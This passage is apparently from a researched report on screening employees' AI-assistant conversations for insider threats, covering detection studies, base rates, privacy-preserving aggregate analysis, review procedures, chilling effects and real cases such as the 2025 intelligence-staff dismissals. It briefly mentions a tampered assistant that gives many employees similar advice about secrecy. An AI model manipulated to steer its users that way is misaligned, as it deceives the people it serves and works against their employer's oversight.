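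In the main test, all ten models identified the disgruntled employee and the thief. Eight also flagged an innocent man, Chris, whose account the thief had used after a deceptive phone call. They noted that the strange login came from an unfamiliar device but still treated it as evidence against him. Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him, citing the unfamiliar device and his normal work that same day. A program that reads AI conversations could similarly flag an employee for prompts that a thief typed into their account.

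The test included email and workplace chat messages, so the models had to judge some written text. However, it covered only one simulated company, and its main scores excluded the careless developer.

The other two studies used computer logs. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, worked with a well-known set of simulated logs covering 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious. "Zero-shot" means that the models had no labeled examples to learn from. One model scored each group of ten events on 17 risks, such as USB drive use or activity outside working hours. A second model processed those scores in order and classified each group as malicious or not.

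The best version caught 94.5% of the malicious groups, with a precision of 48.6%. Flagging every group would have given a precision of 46%, because 46% of the groups in the sample were malicious. Based on the published figures, the best version flagged about 86% of the harmless groups.

The harmless groups in the sample were hard to distinguish from the malicious ones because they came from the malicious employees' own records shortly before and after their attacks. The false-positive rate for ordinary staff could therefore be much lower. Alghamdi and colleagues do not claim to have measured that rate in real use, and they expect precision to be lower in normal activity, which is mostly harmless.

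Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) created 385 log entries, four of which represented insider threats, for *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o both found all four in each of three runs. On average, Sonnet also flagged 10.1% of the harmless entries and GPT-4o flagged 44.5%.

About one in 11 of Sonnet's flags was real when threats made up 1% of the data. If only one entry in 10,000 were a threat and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 1,000 would be real. The four threats in the data are too few to show that a model rarely misses one. Sonnet may also have had an advantage, because Gelman and colleagues used the same model to create the data.

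Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on all these tests. Conversations may be easier to judge than log entries because employees often explain why they are asking, or harder because people discuss many things they never do. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

Anthropic has published some evidence from real AI conversations, although its classifiers look for violations of its usage policy, not for insiders. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reports that these classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications, programming questions related to security or networks, and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Office staff write plenty of the first two, and both could also look like signs of an insider threat. The classifiers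 also missed many violations, flagging only 60% of the conversations in a group of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content.

### Screening in stages

No single test is good enough, so a program can use several in turn. A typical sequence applies rules for marked documents, then a language-model classifier, then a comparison with access records, and people review only the conversations that are left.

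**Rules for marked documents** are inexpensive and easy for employees to understand. Restricted material is also much more common in conversations than espionage. If one conversation in 10,000 contained it, or 11,000 a year in the example, about one flag in 14 would be real at the same detection and false-positive rates as before, compared with one in 6,900 for the insiders' conversations. A rule that requires an exact marking should raise the share of real flags further, though it will miss text that an employee has retyped or summarized.

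A restricted document in a conversation is worth following up even without a second suspicious sign. In Flynt's simulation, the main screening escalated an employee only after two suspicious signs, so it could not catch the developer whose only fault was leaving passwords in code. A separate scanner had to look for exposed passwords. An employer should likewise send document matches straight to the staff who handle data leaks, without putting them through the later stages.

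**A language-model classifier** can search the remaining conversations for preparation or motive, which rules mostly can't detect. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that their system could summarize and group 100,000 conversations for $48.81. At that price, 110 million conversations would cost about $54,000, much less than ten analysts would cost. Threat screening is a different task and may cost more, but analysts' time is likely to remain the larger expense.

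The employer could use a second language model to check the first one's flags. This would reduce the analysts' work, but both models may wrongly flag the same harmless conversation. A second model is most useful when it receives information the first one lacked, such as the employee's job role.

**Access records** supply evidence from outside the conversation. Suppose that 1% of harmless employees have opened files their jobs don't require, and that half of the telling conversations come from insiders who have done the same. Suppose also that a human reviewer then dismisses 90% of the remaining harmless conversations and one of the real ones. The example would shrink as follows:

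| After this stage | Harmless conversations | Telling conversations | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 110 million | 20 | 1 in 5.5 million |
| Language-model classifier | 110,000 | 16 | 1 in 6,900 |
| Access records | 1,100 | 8 | 1 in 140 |
| Human review | 110 | 7 | 1 in 17 |

At ten minutes per conversation, the human stage now takes about 185 hours a year, so analysts could spend an hour on each conversation instead. But the stages together lose 13 of the 20 telling conversations, because each one discards some real cases along with the harmless ones.

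The improvement also depends on the two kinds of evidence being independent. System administrators ask AI assistants about security alerts and open files all over the company for their job. If 20% of the wrongly flagged conversations came from people with unusual access, 22,000 would pass the third stage instead of 1,100, and about one in 2,750 would be real. Comparing administrators with other administrators rather than the whole workforce would reduce this problem.

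An employer can also check access records first. Software then has to read the conversations of only about 500 harmless employees, who have 1.1 million conversations a year. Under the same assumptions, this produces the same 1,100 false flags and eight real ones, because the likelihood ratios multiply in any order. But neither people nor software read the conversations of the other 99% of harmless employees. That is a strong reason to start with access records, which contain no private text.

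Checking access records first would miss the same insiders as the original order, including anyone who steals only files they need for their job. Patrick Yaroch's searches for wallet information might have been hard to notice for this reason.

### What trends across a workforce can show

An employer may want to know things about its staff as a whole, such as which tasks they use AI for or whether many of them are asking about layoffs. It can answer such questions with privacy-preserving aggregate analysis, without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio is one of the best-documented systems for this.

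Clio uses a language model to write a short summary of each conversation, covering details such as the task the user wanted done but leaving out private ones. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. An analyst sees something like "help with debugging code" and the size of the cluster.

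In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

Clio discards small clusters to protect individuals, which also makes it unsuitable for finding a lone insider. One employee's questions about selling a design would form too small a cluster to keep. If Clio instead placed them in a large cluster about contracts, they would be hard to spot among thousands of ordinary requests. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

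A change in the totals does not identify anyone either. Suppose job-search questions rise from 2% to 3% of conversations in the example. That is 1.1 million more conversations a year, an increase that a rumor of layoffs could explain but the five insiders' 20 telling conversations could not. Managers might learn from the trend that staff are worried about their jobs, but it gives an analyst no reason to suspect a particular employee who asked for help with a résumé.

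Aggregate analysis is more useful when many conversations share the same problem. Clio found networks of accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. An employer could use the same method to check for a tampered assistant that gives many employees similar advice about secrecy. It could also identify which harmless topics its classifier keeps flagging, as Anthropic did, and correct the classifier.

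The results can still mislead. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through the system, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. A badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and the researchers had trouble catching such errors because they saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations. An employer that asked how many staff "express disloyalty" could get a precise percentage that mostly reflected how the model interpreted the phrase. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations, but none came from Anthropic's Team, Enterprise or API customers, so the pilot did not test the method on office assistants.

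Employees also need to know which protections the employer has switched on. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its policies, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can link the results to individual accounts. An employer could make the same change and turn an analysis of trends into surveillance of individuals. Even with the protections on, a report on a team of 12 may let colleagues guess who wrote what. Clio's definition of private information therefore covers small groups, including a business with 15 people. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) demonstrated on a local copy of Clio that aggregate summaries can also leak one person's details to a determined attacker.

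## Reviewing a flagged conversation and protecting staff

After software has reduced millions of conversations to a short list, a person has to decide what to do about each one. Most flagged conversations are harmless, so a good review procedure closes most cases quickly and with little reading.

A reviewer needs information from more than one office. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), a manual from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, recommends that insider-risk programs work with management, human resources, lawyers, physical security, information technology and data owners. Any of these offices may be able to answer a question about a case, but few need to see what the employee wrote.

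### From a flag to a decision

One workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Find out who wrote the text and what their job is. The reviewer starts with the type of flag, the time, the account and the device, without the text. The words may not be the account holder's, and some jobs involve asking about data theft.
2. Look for evidence outside the conversation, such as unusual file access or an unreported trip. If there is none, close the case. The exceptions are a restricted document that has already left the organization and a possible danger to someone's life.
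3. Decide who may open the text, and how much of it. Someone outside the analyst's team should approve this. A clinician is a better reader than an investigator for a message about despair. The reader needs the exchange around the flag but not the employee's other conversations.
4. Choose between support, correction and investigation. Support is for someone who is struggling, and correction is for someone who broke a rule without meaning harm. An investigation should require some evidence of deliberate harm from outside the conversation.
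5. Record the reason for each decision. The first entry should come before anyone opens the text, so that nobody can justify the reading afterward by what it turned up.
6. Tell the employee that someone read the conversation, and why. This can wait during an investigation, but whoever approves the delay should set a date for reviewing it.
7. Delete what proved harmless, including the flag, the score, the reviewer's notes and any copy in a second archive, unless the law requires the organization to keep it.

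The second step will miss some real insider threats, including employees who steal only files they need for their work. An employer that drops this step will catch a few more of them, but its staff will read far more harmless conversations.

### A restricted file and a deadline

Owen, a hypothetical engineer, has to send a customer a two-page summary by 8 a.m. At 9:40 the night before, he pastes a restricted test report into a public chatbot on his work laptop and asks for a shorter version. Monitoring software detects the report's restricted marking and flags the conversation.

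The reviewer confirms that Owen was using his own laptop and login. The report belongs to his project, his calendar shows the deadline, and the access records show no unusual copying, but he had no permission to use that chatbot. A member of the data-leak team then opens this one conversation, because the company has to know exactly which text went out.

Owen needs correction. The team tells him the next morning, partly because he can delete the chat and list any other files he has shared this way. He can also explain why he didn't use the company's own assistant. If that assistant rejects long documents, the company should fix it. The company asks the chatbot's provider to erase the text and keeps a short incident record. After assessing the exposure, the company deletes its copy of the conversation.

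An investigation would be justified if Owen had also copied 400 files from another project to a removable drive that night, because the deadline wouldn't explain those copies.

Incidents like Owen's are too common for a program to treat each one as suspected theft. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reports that Harmonic Security found sensitive information in 4.4% of a million prompts and 22% of 20,000 uploaded files, all sampled from the second quarter of 2025. The vendor probably counts more than restricted-marked information as sensitive, but even a tenth of its rate for prompts would mean 4,400 incidents per million prompts.

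### An analyst in despair

Ruth, a hypothetical budget analyst, writes to her office's AI assistant about her supervisor: "He humiliates me in every meeting and I hate him. I can't see a way out of this." A classifier flags the message for distress and grievance.

Here a clinician from the company's employee assistance program has to read the exchange before anyone checks access records, because someone must quickly find out whether Ruth or her supervisor is in danger. "A way out" could refer to her job or to her life, and the surrounding messages may show which. If Ruth had described a plan to hurt herself or someone else, the clinician would contact her at once and call emergency services if necessary.

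Suppose the exchange shows that Ruth is exhausted and wants to change departments. A counselor offers her a confidential conversation and tells her how the company learned that she was unhappy. A security analyst doesn't need to see what she wrote to check whether her file access has changed. It hasn't, so security staff have no reason to do anything more.

Nobody should ask the supervisor for background, since he could work out what Ruth had written and retaliate. If other employees have complained about him, human resources can look into those complaints without referring to Ruth's message. The company then deletes the message and the classifier's label, because a label such as "hostile to management" could resurface when she applies for a promotion.

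Ruth may feel spied on even after such careful treatment. The assistant could instead have shown her the counselor's number and a crisis line, without alerting anyone or having a person read the conversation. In most conversations like hers, this would provide the useful part of the response. It would not be enough for someone who has a definite plan and ignores the number, so the case for human review is much stronger there.

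### How people write when others may read it

People use AI assistants to think aloud, so the logs contain half-formed opinions people wouldn't put in an email. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared accounts for ChatGPT and similar tools, and interviewed 36 account sharers. One interviewee asked the assistant whether his girlfriend was at fault in a quarrel, and she read the question and challenged him about it. A mother who read what her son had written after a scolding felt "it would have been better not to have read them at all".

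People changed what they wrote when they knew others could read their chats. Some used more formal wording or avoided personal subjects. Others deleted their chats, used temporary ones or opened a separate free account for private questions.

This is direct evidence that people censor themselves in AI conversations, but the possible readers were relatives, friends, colleagues and strangers who split the cost, not an employer's security office. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, so the study can't show how common the behavior is. Employees might be more cautious because their employer can fire them, but they may also forget about a login notice they see every day.

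Two other studies describe the kind of openness that monitoring could discourage. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reported telling a chatbot more when it seemed empathetic. One had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for their father. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of the 15 people interviewed by an AI system found it easier to open up because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. Neither study tested what happens when employers say they will read the conversation, but saying so would remove the feeling of privacy that those five described.

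### Trust and rule-breaking under other monitoring

The evidence on trust and rule-breaking comes from other kinds of workplace monitoring, such as video cameras and software that tracks computer use. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 233 results from 70 independent samples. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

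| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 0.09 |

Counterproductive behavior includes working slowly on purpose, wasting resources and humiliating coworkers. A correlation of 0.09 is small and accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. It gives no support to the idea that monitored staff generally behave better, though it doesn't show that monitoring leads anyone to spy.

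Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, found a similar pattern in a survey of more than 100 US employees. Monitored employees were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. Because employers may monitor more closely where staff already misbehave, the researchers also ran an experiment with 200 employees. They told half that they were working under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored group was more likely to cheat.

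The researchers think this happens because monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct and leave it to whoever is watching. Monitored participants cheated less when they felt the administrator had treated them fairly. The researchers varied the fairness of the treatment by changing how respectfully the administrator behaved and whether participants received a promised reward.

The purpose of monitoring seems to matter too. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which performance fell and deviant behavior rose when supervisors used monitoring for control. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) found that workers whose employers monitored openly and less invasively had more positive attitudes. Reading private conversations is about as invasive as monitoring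 gets, so employers have good reason to read few of them and to be open about when they do.

### Whether people still ask for help

Monitoring employees for signs of distress could also stop them from seeking treatment. DCSA (2024) tells cleared staff that it has not denied or revoked anyone's clearance solely for seeking mental health care, but acknowledges that many still fear this. The research on that fear concerns doctors, counselors and screening questionnaires, not conversations with AI.

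About 44% of military personnel worry that leaders would treat them differently if they sought mental health care, according to the review *Alcohol Use and Operational Readiness in the U.S. Active-duty Military*. Airline pilots, who can lose their medical certificate, appear even more wary. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* describes a study in which 81% of participants were unwilling to use support from their employer or regulator because it might lead to disclosure.

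*Outpatient Mental Health Treatment Utilization and Military Career Impact* cites a finding that is more relevant to monitoring notices. Service members were less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts in a risk assessment when they knew their answers could lead to a referral to a behavioral health provider. Even the prospect of help discouraged some people from answering openly, and a notice that mentions an insider-threat office could well discourage more.

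More encouragingly, the defense contractor Leidos surveyed 300 prospective hires for cleared jobs and found that a large majority saw seeking help as a positive and were willing to disclose their own history, according to FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process*. Applicants may be less willing to disclose it once they have a clearance to lose. The US Army also tested confidential alcohol treatment, starting in 2009, and found that soldiers used it.

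DCSA encourages cleared staff to seek care, but its insider-threat center's October 2025 bulletin lists seeking psychiatric advice from AI tools as concerning behavior. An employee who is afraid to see a doctor may try a chatbot first, and the bulletin gives that person a reason to tell nobody. The agency could argue, often correctly, that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a doctor.

### Early contact and deterrence

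Supporters of monitoring can reply that unaddressed distress is dangerous too. The Military Health System's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances* (2024) states that seeking support does not put a clearance at risk but that a mental health crisis could. If a counselor had reached someone like Ruth a month before her breakdown, she might have kept her health and her job. Such contact might also occasionally prevent violence like the Washington Navy Yard shooting.

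In a manual based on more than 3,000 insider incidents, Gardner and colleagues advise employers to respond to disruptive behavior, deal with workplace problems early and reduce stress. They also report that insider misbehavior is less common where employees feel that their organization supports them. But the incident collection covers people whom courts convicted or found liable, so it can show which stresses came before an attack, but not how many employees had the same stresses and harmed nobody.

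Much of this advice also works without conversation logs. An employer can train supervisors, offer confidential counseling and transfer someone who is in conflict with a manager. Reading AI conversations could also reach some employees who hide their distress from everyone at work. It is unknown whether it would reach more people than it drives away from the assistant, and the military findings are a reason to doubt that it would.

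Notice of monitoring may also deter misconduct. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has reduced specific offenses in some settings, such as theft by restaurant workers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment with 768 telemarketing employees who earned bonuses for donation pledges. The company checked some pledges with the donors but secretly changed how many bad calls it reported back to employees, so that cheating seemed easier to get away with. A monitoring notice would probably deter mainly the "rational cheaters" of the title, rather than people motivated from within.

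Both examples involve a specific offense with a clear test. A manager can count the money in a till or phone a donor, but has no comparable way to check whether a bitter remark is a threat. Deterrence also depends on what employees believe, not on how much anyone reads. An employer could deter some people by announcing that it will open a person's log after a leak or theft, without routinely reading anyone's conversations.

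### The 2025 dismissals of intelligence staff

An employer can use stored conversations for purposes that have little to do with spying or sabotage. In February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, ordered the dismissal of more than 100 intelligence officers from 15 agencies over messages in an internal chat system. Those messages were between people, but an employer could use an archive of AI conversations in the same way.

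The National Security Agency (NSA) ran the system on Intelink, a secure government network. The two channels were called "LBTQA" and "IC_Pride_TWG", according to ABC News' *100 intelligence staffers to be fired for engaging in explicit chats* (2025). Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist, published excerpts in which officers discussed gender transition, hormone therapy and polyamory, sometimes in sexually explicit terms. According to NBC San Diego's *Tulsi Gabbard fires more than 100 intelligence officers over messages*, a few messages criticized Gabbard, and three people celebrated the death of the televangelist Pat Robertson.

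Gabbard called the conduct "an egregious violation of trust" and a breach of basic professional standards. She said the dismissals were part of a wider effort to remove bad actors and restore public confidence in the agencies. The NSA attributed the possible misuse to "a small group of individuals" and was still investigating.

Critics argued that the excerpts were selective. The Advocate's *Tulsi Gabbard purges intelligence officers over out-of-context conversations* reports that the channels had been support spaces for LGBTQ+ staff for years, and that many of the messages dated from 2022 to 2024. The administration closed such employee groups in January 2025. Erin in the Morning's *The New McCarthyism*, published in an advocacy newsletter, compares the dismissals to the Lavender Scare of the 1950s, when up to 10,000 federal employees lost their jobs or had to resign. At the time, officials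 portrayed gay staff as vulnerable to blackmail, although a blackmailer could use the threat of dismissal itself.

An agency could reasonably discipline employees for writing sexually explicit messages on a work system, but Gabbard's order left little time to judge individuals. Her memo went out on a Tuesday and told agencies to identify those who had participated in the chatroom, dismiss them and revoke their clearances by Friday, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Spy Chief Fires Officials, Citing Explicit Transgender Chat* (2025). Her office later described the order as applying to employees who had engaged in the explicit chats. In three days, an agency could easily confuse them with a colleague who had only asked about health insurance.

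Rufo said he got the transcripts from a current and a former NSA employee. If so, the affair began with insiders passing internal records to an outsider, the kind of disclosure insider-threat programs exist to prevent.

The inquiry grew on March 14, less than three weeks after the memo, when ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard Announces Investigation into IC Chats, Leaks* (2025) announced an examination of all chat groups across the agencies' classified and unclassified systems. In the same release, ODNI promised to pursue leakers and publicized a new line for staff to bring concerns directly to Gabbard's office. The line might help someone whose own agency had ignored a complaint, but it would be little use to anyone complaining about the director.

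Later that year The Washington Post reported that Gabbard's Director's Initiatives Group had sought emails and chat logs from several intelligence agencies and planned to analyze them with AI. Marcus, relaying the report in The Independent, writes that the alleged aim was to find employees who opposed the administration's agenda and that the attempt had not succeeded. One of the Post's sources warned that the combined records would be a "treasure trove" for foreign spies. Democratic lawmakers warned of political screening in a letter to the acting inspector general, which Rep. Lofgren's office published.

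The group's own account, ODNI's *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)*, describes its work as rooting out politicization and exposing unauthorized disclosures. Gabbard told Reuters in February 2026 that she had wound the group down and reassigned its members (*Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force*, 2026).

A dispute that did not involve employees' messages suggests that written procedures can protect staff. Intelligence agencies tried to dismiss 19 officers because they had worked on diversity programs. A federal appeals court held that the agencies had to follow their own binding rules on reassignment and internal appeals, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Fourth Circuit prevents firing of 19 intelligence officers assigned to DEI programs* (2026). The agencies asked for a rehearing in August 2026. If the ruling stands, a review procedure in a binding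 regulation should protect staff better than one in an office handbook.

### OpenAI's search for leakers

In February 2026 The Information reported, citing a single unnamed source, that OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff enter the text of a news article about the company's internal operations. The system, which has access to internal documents, Slack messages and email, then looks for files or channels containing the same information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

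OpenAI has valuable secrets, and the alleged bugging of its conference room later that year shows that the danger was real. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI uses ChatGPT to identify internal leakers by analyzing employee data* (2026), a newsletter item, gives the purpose as protecting trade secrets and models from competitors. The method also has an advantage over continuous screening because it starts with a known event, so nobody has to guess from an employee's mood whether a leak might happen.

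Having access to a document is weak evidence of leaking it. If 60 people could open a document and one of them was the source, each has a 1 in 60 chance of being that person before any other evidence. If the article also draws on a second document, and only eight people could open both, the chance for each of those eight rises to 1 in 8. Both figures assume the source read the documents directly and didn't hear about them from a colleague. Investigators could use the list of people with access to decide where to look next, but being on it would be a poor reason to question someone as a suspect.

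The search also doesn't distinguish between an employee who tells a reporter that the company skipped a safety test and one who reveals a product plan to help a competitor. A whistleblower who goes to the press may have less legal protection than one who goes to a regulator, but a broad search of messages could also expose the one who went to the regulator if they had discussed the report with a colleague on Slack.

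Staff who know about such searches could become reluctant to raise safety concerns in writing, even internally. To reduce this risk, a company could have someone outside the security team read the article first and decide whether it describes possible wrongdoing. If it does, the company should investigate the wrongdoing, and the security team should not search for the source without outside approval. In any search, the security team should also check only access records at first, and open messages only later and for a recorded reason.

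### What the safeguards can and cannot prevent

Six safeguards could make misuse less likely. No published study appears to test how well they work in insider-threat programs, so readers have to judge their value from the failures they address.

| Safeguard | Failure it helps prevent | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | One analyst opens a log out of curiosity or spite | Both people follow an improper order |
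| Audit of analysts | Snooping goes unnoticed | The auditor accepts a false but plausible reason |
| Protected topics | Security staff see health, union or whistleblower matters | Software misses the topic or hides a real threat |
| Short retention | Officials judge old messages by new rules | Evidence of a slow theft disappears |
| Outside oversight | Managers expand the program's purpose | The overseer lacks access or independence |
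| Published counts | A program finds almost nothing and nobody knows | An individual decision is unfair |

Two-person approval works best when the second person has a different boss and can refuse without risking their job. It would probably have done little in February 2025, because the order came from the top of the intelligence community.

The study of shared accounts gives a good reason to audit analysts. Of the 36 people Song and colleagues interviewed, 30 admitted looking at other people's chats, often because they were curious and knew that looking left no trace. Analysts have professional duties and more to lose, but they are probably curious too. An employer should log every search analysts run and every conversation they open, and keep the log where they can't alter it. Telling employees afterward that their conversations were opened adds another check. Song and colleagues cite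 earlier research in which people spied on their partners less when their partners could tell.

A list of protected topics should limit who can read conversations about health, union activity, legal advice, religion, politics and reports of wrongdoing. These conversations aren't entirely private, because software has to process the text to recognize the topics. A thief could also try to avoid review by mentioning a lawyer in every prompt, so the limit needs exceptions for immediate danger to life and for restricted documents. Someone outside the security office should decide whether an exception applies.

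A 90-day retention limit on the intelligence chat system would have erased most of the messages from 2022 to 2024 before the rules changed, though not copies that someone had already made. Such a limit could also destroy messages that help an employee, such as a supervisor's written permission to use a tool. An employee under investigation should be able to ask the employer to preserve these records.

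Outside oversight can come from an inspector general, a works council or an independent auditor. The overseer needs to see actual cases, including closed ones, and must be able to report without the program's approval. One weakness of relying on outsiders is that they may not know what is being planned. The lawmakers wrote their letter about Gabbard's group after a newspaper had revealed the plan, and they might not have known about it without the leak.

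Publishing the number of conversations reviewed and their outcomes would let employees and outsiders judge whether the reviews are worthwhile. Suppose an employer reports that reviewers opened 1,100 conversations in a year. They offered support in 60 cases, corrected 150 employees, opened 12 investigations and closed the other 878 without action. Two investigations confirmed deliberate harm, so reviewers opened 550 conversations for each confirmed case. Publishing these figures would not reveal the triggers that programs want to keep secret. In an office of 40 people, though, reporting even one offer of support could identify someone, so small employers should combine several years or give the figures only to an outside overseer.
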